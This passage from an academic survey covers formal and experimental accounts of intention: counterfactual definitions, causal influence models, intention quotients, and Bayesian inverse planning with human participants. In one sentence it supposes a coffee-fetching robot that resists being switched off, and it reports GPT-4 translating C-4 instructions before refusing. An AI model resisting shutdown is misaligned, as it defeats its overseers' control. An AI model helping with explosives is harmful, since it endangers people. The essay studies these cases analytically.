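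Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has more trouble with outcomes that will happen whatever the agent does. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black was certain to succeed. Under their definition, this is true only if Jones has some doubt that Black would succeed. If he were sure that Smith would die either way, fixing the death would change nothing, so the death could never belong to a minimal set. Suppose he chose poison because it is quieter than a gun. The definition would then imply that he intended only to avoid the noise. That kind of answer is right for coffee that will arrive anyway, but it seems wrong for someone who willingly poisons another person.

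What an agent intends also depends on the reference set. In another of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. A second job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress her. This flexibility is reasonable if we think of an intention as explaining why the agent chose one action rather than another, but someone still has to choose which alternatives to compare.

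We can't leave the choice of reference set open, because the definition can fail when two actions are equally good. If two streets to the far café are equally good and the reference set contains every route to both cafés, then the other street is already as good as the one Ana takes, even with no outcomes held fixed. Condition (b) therefore fails for every set of outcomes, and by the definition Ana intends nothing, not even to get coffee. We have to leave the other street out of the reference set to get a sensible answer.

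### Means and side effects

An agent may dislike the means to her end and still intend them. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, if she pulls the lever, she doesn't intend his death, because she would have pulled it even if he were going to survive. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. If the trolley were going to hit something and stop anyway, she would have no reason to pull the lever, so she intends to hit him.

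Whether she intends to *kill* him depends on how we model the case. She does if the model has a single variable for his death, which stops the trolley, but not if being hit and dying are separate variables and only the hit stops it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest the single variable for somebody who can't imagine the man being hit without dying. But a defendant could use separate variables to deny intending almost any harm.

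The definition can fail to count an end as intended when the agent also values the means for its own sake. Suppose a student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10 to her, which will also get her a job worth 10. Fixing the grades fixes the job as well, so the grades alone form a minimal set. Fixing the job alone isn't enough, because she would still study for the grades. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment at the grades solves the problem, since the accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set of their own. But it is a little worrying that whether she intends to get the job depends on including that variable.

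Lawyers object to the counterfactual test for a different reason. Suppose a man blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on it. He would do the same if the passengers were going to survive, so by the test he doesn't intend their deaths. Ashton wants a definition that also covers "oblique" intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Under oblique intent, the law may treat the bomber as a murderer whatever his reasons were. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can reply that they measure blame separately, by how much more likely an act made the outcome than some alternative would have, with an allowance for the burden that alternative would have placed on the agent. The bomber is then to blame for deaths that he didn't intend. This division seems better for explaining why he acted than broadening the meaning of "intend".

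### The test in causal influence models

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, restate the test for structural causal influence models. These are decision networks in which each variable apart from the decision is a fixed function of the nodes that point to it, and all the chance comes from background variables. A setting is one complete assignment of values to the background variables. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in a setting *e* if there are an alternative policy π̂, a set of variables *Y* containing *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in *Y* (including *e* for those in *O*), such that

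E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as under π in those settings]

and no smaller sets of variables or settings would do.

The main change lets us fix an outcome in some settings and not in others. Suppose Ana thinks the far café is open with probability 0.8, and going there is worth 6 while going to the near café is worth 5. If she were going to get the far café's coffee anyway on the mornings when it is open, going to the near café would be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. That is more than 6, so she would go to the near café, which means she intentionally gets the far café's coffee on those mornings. If she were going to end up without coffee anyway on the mornings when the far café is closed, going to the near café would be worth only 3.8. She would still go to the far café, so she doesn't intend to go without coffee.

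This removes the need to look for the best outcome. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user keeps watching. The best outcome for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition implies that this is the only case in which the algorithm intends the user to watch. On the new definition, it intends the user to watch in the cases where its choice of video affects whether they do. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision causes that outcome.

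They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path of arrows from the decision through that outcome to the utility. Such a path isn't enough to establish intention. Ana's wet shoes lie on one, since her route affects them and they affect her utility, but she doesn't intend to get them wet.

Means still count as intended under this test. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to work the espresso machine, because it could skip either step if somebody else were going to do it. If it resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee, it intends that resistance too.

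### Tests on learning agents and a language model

Observers rarely know an agent's utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which requires only that the agent's policy changes when we fix the outcome. It builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy. The two versions agree if the agent would choose a best policy under any change to its environment, and would depart from the alternative only if doing so strictly increased its utility.

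They first applied the definition to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers guaranteed it the coin by putting the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, which suggests that it had not been running to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it intended to get them. The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because nobody checked it in combination with other outcomes.

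Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that it had intended him to get medical help. They also gave it the goal of getting a user to say "banana". It dropped its hints if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey" and then changed its hints.

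In one problematic trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, as Louis didn't recognise his uncle, or that it may have known but given more weight to avoiding harm after the explicit mention. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A control like "apple" would help. If GPT-4 also refused when the user named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, his knowledge would not explain the refusal.

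These demonstrations used a handful of prompts on a model that is now old. Later work has mostly taken the definition in other directions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to designs, counting an outcome as intended if the system's architecture was chosen in order to cause it. This version tells us more about the designer's intentions than about the system's.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions have been rewarded without learning a model of what those actions do. It starts from Antony Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, though it is a stretch to say that a model-free agent believes anything about results. The behavioural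 test is harder for such an agent to pass. If Ana had learned to walk to the far café purely by habit, she would keep walking there for a while after her friend began bringing her its coffee. The test would then imply that she had never walked there to get the coffee.

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) looks for intended effects in data. Ordinary causal inference controls for an action's causes, but Compagno proposes controlling for some of its effects.

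### Measuring intention from a policy

Other researchers start from how likely an agent's policy makes an event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare this probability with the highest and lowest that any policy could have achieved in the same MDP. Their intention quotient at a state *s* is

ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

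The measure is 1 if the agent does everything possible to bring the event about and 0 if it does everything possible to prevent it. The denominator is called the scope of agency. When it is small, the agent can't make much difference, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it intends.

Their case study is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, next to a parked truck that blocks the view. In that run, the car's quotient averaged 0.73 and the scope of agency averaged 0.18. They had decided in advance to draw no conclusion from a scope below 0.5, so they generated similar collisions with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. With 21 runs in all, the scope reached 0.50 and the quotient reached 0.84, above their threshold of 0.75 for intentional behaviour.

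They then compared three drivers. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's thesis, explains that the first was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second ignored pedestrians, and the third was cautious. The first had a final quotient of 0.86 and the third 0.14. The second stayed at about 0.53 through 100 runs, and the method never reached a verdict on it. The measure therefore ranked the drivers correctly, though the researchers had made both the scenario and the drivers by hand.

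Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, need even less information. They watch an agent, count what it does in each state and what happens next, and build a graph of the resulting probabilities. A person then suggests a desire, such as ordering coffee at the far café. The agent's intention to fulfil that desire is the probability that it will do so from its current state, added up over all the paths that lead to fulfilment. An observer attributes the intention only if this probability reaches a chosen threshold.

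Neither method solves the side-effect problem. Suppose again that the far café is certainly open, that only the road there has puddles, and that the town clock will strike ten during Ana's walk.

| What happens when Ana goes to the far café | Intended, by the counterfactual test? | Intention quotient | Probability in her policy graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets its coffee | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Her shoes get wet | No | 1 | 1 |
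| The clock strikes ten | No | Undefined (scope of agency is 0) | 1 |

The quotient excludes the clock's striking, because the clock would strike whatever she did. A policy graph excludes it only if nobody suggests that she desires it. But both measures give the wet shoes the same score as the coffee, and would give the same score to any means she had to use.

We could distinguish the coffee from the wet shoes by imagining that the puddles are on the way to the near café instead. Ana would still go to the far one, and her quotient for wet shoes would fall to 0. But the procedure in the car study keeps only scenarios that end in the event under investigation, so it would exclude this one.

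Both methods also leave out what the agent believes. In the thesis's example, a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would score as if it intended to speed, although it is trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba replies that other road users face the same danger either way. That is a good reason to hold the manufacturer to account, but not to say that the car intends to break the limit.

### Commitment over time

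Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition concerns an agent's reasons for an action when she chooses it. They note that Cohen and Levesque's theory is more complicated partly because it covers plans over time, which require the agent to stay committed. Ward and colleagues hold that their definition captures commitment because an agent chooses a whole policy, which settles her later actions. But they define only the intention with which someone acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future.

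The difference shows when an agent can reconsider. Suppose Ana has set out for the near café, worth 5, and hears news that raises her probability for the far one to 0.75, which makes it worth 5.5. If she carries on because she has already decided, the counterfactual test finds no outcome that she carries on for, because carrying on is worse than switching even before we fix any outcome. We can add saving herself the trouble of thinking to the model as an outcome if that is her reason, but there is nothing to add if she simply treats the matter as settled. The test also can't distinguish Ana, before the news, from someone with the same reasons who would switch on hearing it.

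*Towards Responsible AI* defines an agent as committed to a goal if, from some point in a run onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the goal is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This improves on Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which has to persist however slim its chances become. As stated, though, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Once an agent has reached the goal, the goal is certain, so the condition on the quotient no longer applies. In any run that ends at the goal, the agent therefore counts as committed from the last step, even if it got there by accident. To rule this out, the definition would have to require a high quotient over some stretch of the run in which the outcome was still open.

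Even then, an agent that recalculated at every step and kept getting the same answer would look just as committed as one that had stopped deliberating. The "commitment threshold" in a policy graph doesn't help, because it measures how sceptical the observer is. If Ana looks at the far café's windows and goes there only when they are lit, her probability of getting its coffee is 0.54 before she looks and 0.871 once she sees lights. An observer with a threshold of 0.5 would say that she already intended to get it before she looked, and one with a threshold of 0.6 would say that she formed the intention when she saw the lights.

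## Do people attribute mental states in the way the model says?

An observer needs many records of an agent's behaviour to build a policy graph, but people can see someone walk past a café once and already have some idea of what she wants and believes. One theory, called inverse planning, is that they use the formal model in reverse, inferring which beliefs and desires would have led a planner to act as she did. In simple scenes, adults' average judgements come close to the theory's predictions. It is less clear how individuals arrive at those judgements, and most versions of the theory leave out lasting intentions.

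### Running the model backwards

Suppose an observer sees Ana walk past the near café towards the far one, and knows that the near one is worth 5 to her. He thinks she assigns a probability of either 0.6 or 0.9 to the far café being open, and that its coffee is worth either 10 or 14 to her. At first he considers all four combinations equally likely. He assumes she chooses by softmax with β = 1.

| Ana's belief | Value of the coffee | Expected utility of the far café | Probability that she goes there | Observer's probability after seeing her go |
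|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 6.4 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 10.6 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to the four combinations. The walk makes the first combination unlikely but hardly separates the other three.

His conclusions about belief and desire now depend on each other. He gives a probability of 0.61 to the coffee being worth 14. If he learns that Ana was only 0.6 sure the café was open, that probability rises to 0.75, because she must have had some other reason to go. If he learns that she was 0.9 sure, the probability falls to 0.53.

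In a 2012 thesis, Baker describes this way of understanding people as "intuitive economics". It only requires people to expect one another to be roughly rational, whether or not they are, and to look for the mental states that make an action seem most sensible.

### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested the theory with a story about a hungry student. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. As he leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers tend to conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican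 truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

The model treats the student as a POMDP agent. He always knows where he is, but he sees a truck only when it is in his line of sight. Each truck has a utility for him, and each step he takes has a small penalty. For a single action, the observer's inference is

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

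Here *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the student's belief states before and after he looks, *d* is his desires, *o* is what he sees, *s* is the situation and *a* is what he does. P(*o* | *s*) is the probability that he sees a given thing from where he stands, and P(*b*₁ | *o*, *b*₀) is the Bayesian update of his beliefs. P(*a* | *b*₁, *d*) is a softmax over the expected utility of each move. The last factor is the observer's prior, which Baker and colleagues made roughly uniform over a grid of possible beliefs and utilities. The full model repeats the calculation along the whole path.

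The student is likely to walk past the Korean truck only if he prefers one of the others and thinks it may be behind the building. Once he has seen the Lebanese truck, he is likely to turn back only if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He therefore can't have been hoping for the Lebanese truck, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican one.

In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of 78 scenarios. The scenarios differed in the trucks present, the shape of the building, and the student's starting point and path. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

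The second experiment showed 176 people the path a person took while choosing among three food carts, and asked them to infer where the carts were and which were open. The participants knew that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might each be closed, and that he would search until he found the best one open. If he looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns to the north to eat, the Burmese cart must be in the north and the Afghani cart must be in the west but closed. The participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the model. When the person looked at all three spots before doubling back, several arrangements could explain his path, and both the participants and the model were less certain.

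Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. In one, the agent already knew where everything was. In another, walking had no penalty. The third left out mental states and predicted the ratings directly from cues such as whether the student was moving towards a truck. To guard against overfitting, the researchers fitted each model to some of the scenarios and tested it on others. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

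| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Positions of the carts, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No penalty for walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first experiment's scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. When Baker and colleagues averaged the ratings within each type, the full model's correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

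Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting desires, as one would expect if people infer the two together. The full model captured some subtle effects too. In some animations, the student pauses briefly when he sees the far spot, and the animation ends there. If a truck is in that spot, people take the pause as weak evidence that he was hoping for a different one, but if the spot is empty, they infer nothing from the pause about which truck he wanted.

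### What the correlations leave open

The results for the first experiment cover only 73 of the 78 scenarios. In the other five, the student went the long way around a building when a shorter route would have served him better whatever he wanted or believed. Baker and colleagues left these five out of the main analysis because the model cannot explain them as rational. But people also see one another do things that make no obvious sense, and Dennett's interpreter, who eventually revises the assumption of rationality, has to deal with such cases.

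The motion cues predicted the belief ratings in the first experiment as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within them. The cue model also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, while the full model needed only a value for β. That is a good reason to prefer the full model overall, but these ratings are weak evidence that people reason about planning, since a rule like "he walked towards it, so he thought it was there" predicts them equally well. The second experiment is better evidence because the cues did much worse there.

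The 0.91 correlation for desires is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's predictions had almost no correlation with the ratings among scenarios of the same type (0.07). The ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little to predict, but this also means that the 73 scenarios provide little more evidence about desires than seven would. For beliefs, the model did predict some of the variation within types (0.28).

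The experiments are evidence about which facts affect people's judgements, and several different procedures could produce the same pattern of judgements. Baker and colleagues don't claim that people carry out the model's calculation. They suggest that someone might instead first work out what the student wants without assuming much about his beliefs, and then use that to infer what he believed.

The scenes also left little room for background knowledge. In their 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues describe Harold, who arrives at the library and finds it locked. If it is Sunday morning, he probably thought it was open. If it is midnight on Saturday, he may have known that it was probably closed, but needed a book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may be looking for the night drop box. The formal model represents this kind of knowledge in the observer's starting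 probabilities. Making these roughly uniform kept the experiment simple but left out much of what people know about one another.

### What a player can see and what she values

Jern and Kemp ran separate tests of whether people can infer what someone knows and what she values. In their game, a machine picks two different shapes from a set of three and shows them in two boxes. A player then picks a shape for a third box and gets 10 points for each of the machine's shapes that hers doesn't match. Before she chooses, a card may cover both of the machine's boxes, one of them or neither. Fifteen students looked at records of ten rounds and judged which card the player had used. This amounts to inferring which information edges are present in a decision network.

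A player who sees both shapes can always pick the third one. If she sees only one, she can avoid it but has an even chance of matching the other. If she sees neither, the probability that all three shapes differ is 1/3. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees one round with three different shapes should therefore assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 to her having seen two, one and no shapes, respectively. After ten such rounds, he should be 99.9 per cent sure that she saw both.

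The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the predictions of a decision network whose player maximises expected utility. The correlation was much lower, 0.61, when the player chose each shape with a probability proportional to its expected utility. It was 0.45 for a purely logical model, which rejected a card only when the record would be impossible with that card.

A Bayesian network that tested for statistical dependence between the boxes, without assuming that the player wanted points, did better than the logical model at 0.86. But it could infer nothing from a single round, whereas people began to suspect after one round that the player could see both boxes. It also did not reproduce how sharply people changed their minds when a player first matched a shape.

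In a second version, the player saw both shapes, but the card covered some boxes when the points were counted. Seventeen students had to infer which shapes mattered to her score. The maximising network again did well (0.92). The Bayesian network could not do the task, because choices are evidence of utilities only if an observer assumes the two are connected. A player who cannot see a box behaves just like one who doesn't care what is in it, so the maximising network made the same predictions in both versions. The students knew whether they were judging knowledge or values only because the experimenters had explained the rules.

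*A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices* (Jern and Kemp, 2015) reports four later experiments in which people predicted choices as well as inferring goals and knowledge from them. Decision networks again accounted for people's answers better than the alternatives tested.

### Preferences and rules of thumb

Social psychologists have long proposed that people infer preferences by simpler rules. For example, if someone chooses the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine, but this is less certain if it is also the only box with a biscuit. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, compared such rules with a model that inverts softmax choice. They gave students 47 choices on cards and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for sweet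 X.

Taking one X instead of a bag of four other sweets is strong evidence of liking X, but taking a bag with X and three other sweets instead of a single sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do it. Bayes' rule accounts for this by dividing the probability that someone who likes X would make the choice by the probability of the choice averaged over all possible preferences. Neither probability alone predicted the students' rankings well, but the complete model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with them.

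A second group judged choices between sets of electric shocks, where X was a shock the person might tolerate better than others. The correlation was still 0.90, but individual students differed more. For 21 of the 39, a rule based on a single feature, such as the number of shocks chosen, did at least as well as the model. The rule had some advantage, because Jern and colleagues fitted it to each student's own answers, and the best feature varied from student to student. Even so, many people may use a rule of thumb for unfamiliar or unpleasant choices. For sweets, by contrast, all ten features together did worse than the model for 13 of the 41 students.

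The rules can also conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A, turning down two other bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a single X, turning down two other single sweets. Rachel chose fewer things, which suggests she wanted X in particular, but Lee gave up more. The psychologist Darren Newtson found in 1974 that people attribute the stronger preference to the person in Rachel's position, but he could not explain why one rule should outweigh the other. Jern and colleagues repeated the result, and their model predicts it without any extra rule. Even if Lee likes X as much as Rachel does, he is less likely to choose his bag than she is to choose X, because one of the other pairs may be worth more to him in total.

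### Expecting other people to make mistakes

Jern and colleagues also tested whether people expect others to always choose the best option. If Rachel always maximised utility, seeing her choose X over A three times would be no more informative than seeing it once. Their 30 participants thought the repeated choice was better evidence of a preference, as it would be if people sometimes chose against their preferences or had other, hidden reasons.

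The shape game doesn't necessarily conflict with this. A perfect maximiser fitted best there, but Jern and Kemp compared it only with a player who made far more mistakes. After a match that only a player who saw neither shape should have made, their students were also less certain than the maximising network predicted, and several wrote that the match might have been a slip. Softmax choice with a high β would allow for such slips in an easy game.

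People also fall short of the model in ways other than random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman study how to infer preferences from people who have false beliefs, plan poorly or discount hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter gives extra weight to immediate rewards, so her preferences can reverse as a temptation gets nearer. Suppose Ana sets out for the near café but turns off towards the far one when she smells baking at the corner. An observer who assumes that her preferences are consistent must conclude that she has learned something or always liked the far café more. An observer who allows for temptation can conclude that she prefers the near café and will regret the detour.

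Baker and colleagues point out that people could attribute rationality to others even where it is lacking. People plan well when they walk towards food, and observers may expect them to do the same with gambles, where they choose less well. On this view, people's surprise at demonstrations of irrational choice is evidence that their intuitive theory of mind assumes rationality. This evidence is limited, since many people who make Allais's choices see nothing odd in them until somebody explains the axiom they violate.

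People also have to choose between explanations that all fit someone's behaviour. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to rate or write such explanations. When the explanations concerned likes and dislikes, people favoured simple ones as well as ones that gave the person a good reason to act. When they concerned what the person knew, simplicity seemed to make no difference. A Bayesian observer could start out favouring simple desires, but it isn't obvious why the observer wouldn't favour simple beliefs too.

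### From probabilities to words

People seldom use numbers in everyday attributions of mental states. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) connects inverse planning to sentences such as "she thinks the key might be in box 2". It builds on a model from earlier that year, described in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024).

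Participants watched a player search boxes for keys that open the way to a gem. One group wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and others rated how likely those sentences were to be true. In the model, a language model translates each sentence into a condition on the probabilities the player assigns. "Believes" requires a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.2 and "certain" at least 0.95, while "knows" requires a belief that is also true. Inverse planning then estimates how likely it is that the player meets the condition.

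On these thresholds, Ana sets out thinking that the far café might be open, but she doesn't believe that it is. After she sees lights, her probability rises to 0.871, and she believes it is open without being certain. We can conclude little from the exact thresholds, however, because Ying and colleagues restricted the player's initial probabilities to multiples of one third to keep the calculation manageable. Any threshold above two thirds therefore has the same effect on those initial probabilities.

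The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The correlation fell to 0.40 for a version whose player moved closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys, and to 0.10 for one whose player already knew where the keys were. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, reached 0.52 at best, though that is weak evidence about current systems.

People's ratings changed sensibly as the player moved. In one scene, the player first walks away from box 3, and people think it fairly likely that he believes the box is empty. He then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. People now doubt that he believes box 3 is empty, but they lower their ratings less for whether he believed it at the start. He may have been sure at first that box 3 was empty, or he may only have thought box 2 was a better choice. The model's ratings changed in the same way.

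The player in this model plans with QMDP, the approximation that gives no value to information. This works because he opens a box to get a key and learns what is inside by opening it. It would work less well for Ana, who stops at the corner only to look.

### People who model one another

The student in the food-truck scenes ignores whoever is watching him, but people often act on what they expect others to think. Suppose Ana's friend is deciding whether to meet her at the near café. The friend needs to predict where Ana will go, which requires a model of her beliefs and utilities. If Ana wonders whether her friend expects her to wander off, she needs a model of her friend's model of her.

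Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi represent this with an interactive POMDP, in which each state has two parts:

interactive state = (state of the world, model of the other agent)

The agent's belief state is a probability distribution over these pairs. A model of the other agent may be "intentional", with beliefs, rewards and the assumption that the agent chooses rationally. It may also be much simpler, such as a rule that the other agent picks every action equally often. After each step, the agent has to work out what the other probably did and observed, and how those observations changed the other's beliefs.

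In a two-player version of the tiger game, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. A player who has heard two growls from the left therefore has to consider whether the other player has opened a door in the meantime, which depends on what the other player has heard. Creaking doors give an unreliable clue. An agent using an ordinary POMDP can model the other player only as noise, with a fixed chance that a door opens on each turn, so it can't learn from experience what the other player is like.

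Agents' models of each other's models can be nested without end, and nobody can compute the infinite nesting exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore start from level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. With at most *M* models at each level, solving a problem at level *l* takes about as much work as solving *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models at each level, a level-3 problem takes about as much work as a thousand POMDPs. An agent that stops at any level may also fail to predict one that reasons further.

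In these terms, Baker and colleagues' observer is at level 1 and the student is at level 0. They leave open whether their approach extends to thoughts like Harold's belief about how beautiful Julie wants him to think she is.

### Children and simulation

Baker and colleagues built their model from ideas that seem to develop early, for example that people move efficiently towards objects and see what is in their line of sight. But they tested it only on adults, and they don't claim it describes what infants are born with. In 2014 Christopher Lucas and colleagues compared children's judgements about 11 choices with a model almost identical to the one for sweets. Evidence about whether infants understand false beliefs is harder to interpret. Some psychologists think infants in the best-known experiments understand that a person can be wrong about where an object is. Others think the infants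 have only learned to associate people, objects and places, which would be a cue-based explanation like the one that matched the full model on beliefs.

Simulation theorists have a different objection to the idea that people apply a theory of mind. They hold that an observer imagines being in the other person's position, or starts by assuming that the other person sees things as she does and then corrects for differences. The experiments don't rule this out. Inverse planning requires the observer to work out what someone with given beliefs and desires would do, and the equations would be the same if she did that by running her own planning on pretend beliefs and desires.

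The two accounts might predict different mistakes. If observers use their own minds as the model, their own preferences should affect their judgements of other people. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, who found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced what they thought others felt about the same candidates, even others who had voted differently. This fits simulation well, but it doesn't rule out the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian observer could also treat her own tastes as evidence of what people generally like.

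### The missing intentions

At every step, the student in the food-truck model makes a new choice based on his current beliefs and desires. People might say that he went around the building to see which truck was there, and that he intended to eat at it if it was the one he wanted. Baker and colleagues accept that their model has no separate goal of finding out which truck is there. It still predicts much of the same behaviour, because looking helps the student get lunch. If the wall had a window near his starting point, the model would sometimes predict that he looks through it first.

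*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) puts intentions between desires and actions. Suppose someone wants either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. Three sequences would satisfy this desire, and each is a possible intention: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, or milk then coffee then scone. The agent picks one by softmax over the reward minus the effort of getting everything, and then takes an efficient route.

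In one map, an agent visits place A and then place C. If she wanted to visit A before C, she had to go in this order, but if she wanted to visit both in any order, she could equally well have gone to C first, so the observed route was only half as likely under the second desire. The 33 participants accordingly favoured the explanation that the order mattered, and favoured it more strongly after seeing her take the same route twice. Over 19 scenarios, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with their judgements. A version that gave more weight to simple desires but checked only whether the route satisfied them had a correlation of 0.80.

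These intentions settle the order of the agent's actions, which is part of what Bratman wanted from plans. But Velez-Ginorio and colleagues assume that she knows everything relevant about her surroundings, so she never learns anything that might make her reconsider. The model has no rule for when she would keep or drop an intention.

Such a rule would change what an observer should infer. Suppose again that Ana walks on to the near café despite news that has made the far one slightly better. An observer who uses inverse planning without commitment can conclude that she distrusts the news, likes the near café more than he thought, or made a mistake. In folk psychology, another possible explanation is that she had already made up her mind. An experimenter could test whether people use this explanation by varying when Ana hears the news. If they do, they should see her going to the near café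 as stronger evidence that she likes it when she hears the news before deciding than when she hears it on the way.

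## Can beliefs and desires be recovered from behaviour?

The people who judged the food-truck student knew the campus, the three trucks and how he moved. An observer who sees only someone's choices has much less information. Suppose Ana goes to the far café on a morning when she can't check beforehand whether it is open. The observer knows that the near café is worth 5 to her and that the longer walk has a utility of −2, but not how likely she thinks it is that the far café is open (*p*) or how much she values its coffee (*u*). Going there is worth *p* × *u* − 2, so her choice shows only that *p* × *u* is more than 7. Many combinations of *p* and *u* fit.

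| Belief that the far café is open | Value of its coffee | Expected utility of going there | Winning tickets in 100 that match a bet on "open" | Most she would give up for a reliable telephone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 | 5.5 | 75 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 5.2 | 90 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 50 | 3.5 |

The last two columns show how further choices could separate the three. The observer can first measure *p* with a bet on the café being open, using Savage's comparison with lottery tickets. If she values the bet the same as a lottery in which 75 tickets in a hundred win, *p* is 0.75. The observer can then improve the near café until she no longer prefers the far one. If that happens when the near café is worth 5.5, *u* is 7.5/0.75, or 10.

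We could also infer *p* from how much she values information. If she would otherwise go to the far café, a reliable call is worth 7(1 − *p*) to her, regardless of how much she likes the coffee.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most of its methods avoid the problem of unknown beliefs by assuming that the agent sees the state and knows how the world works. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs in 2011, but they assumed that the observer knows everything in the POMDP except the rewards. The observer can then compute the agent's beliefs from what the agent has seen, which leaves only its desires to infer. If the coffee was worth 8 to Ana and she was nearly sure the café was open, this approach would lead an observer who wrongly assumed her belief was 0.6 to infer that the coffee was worth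 more than 11.67 to her.

### When the stakes depend on the state

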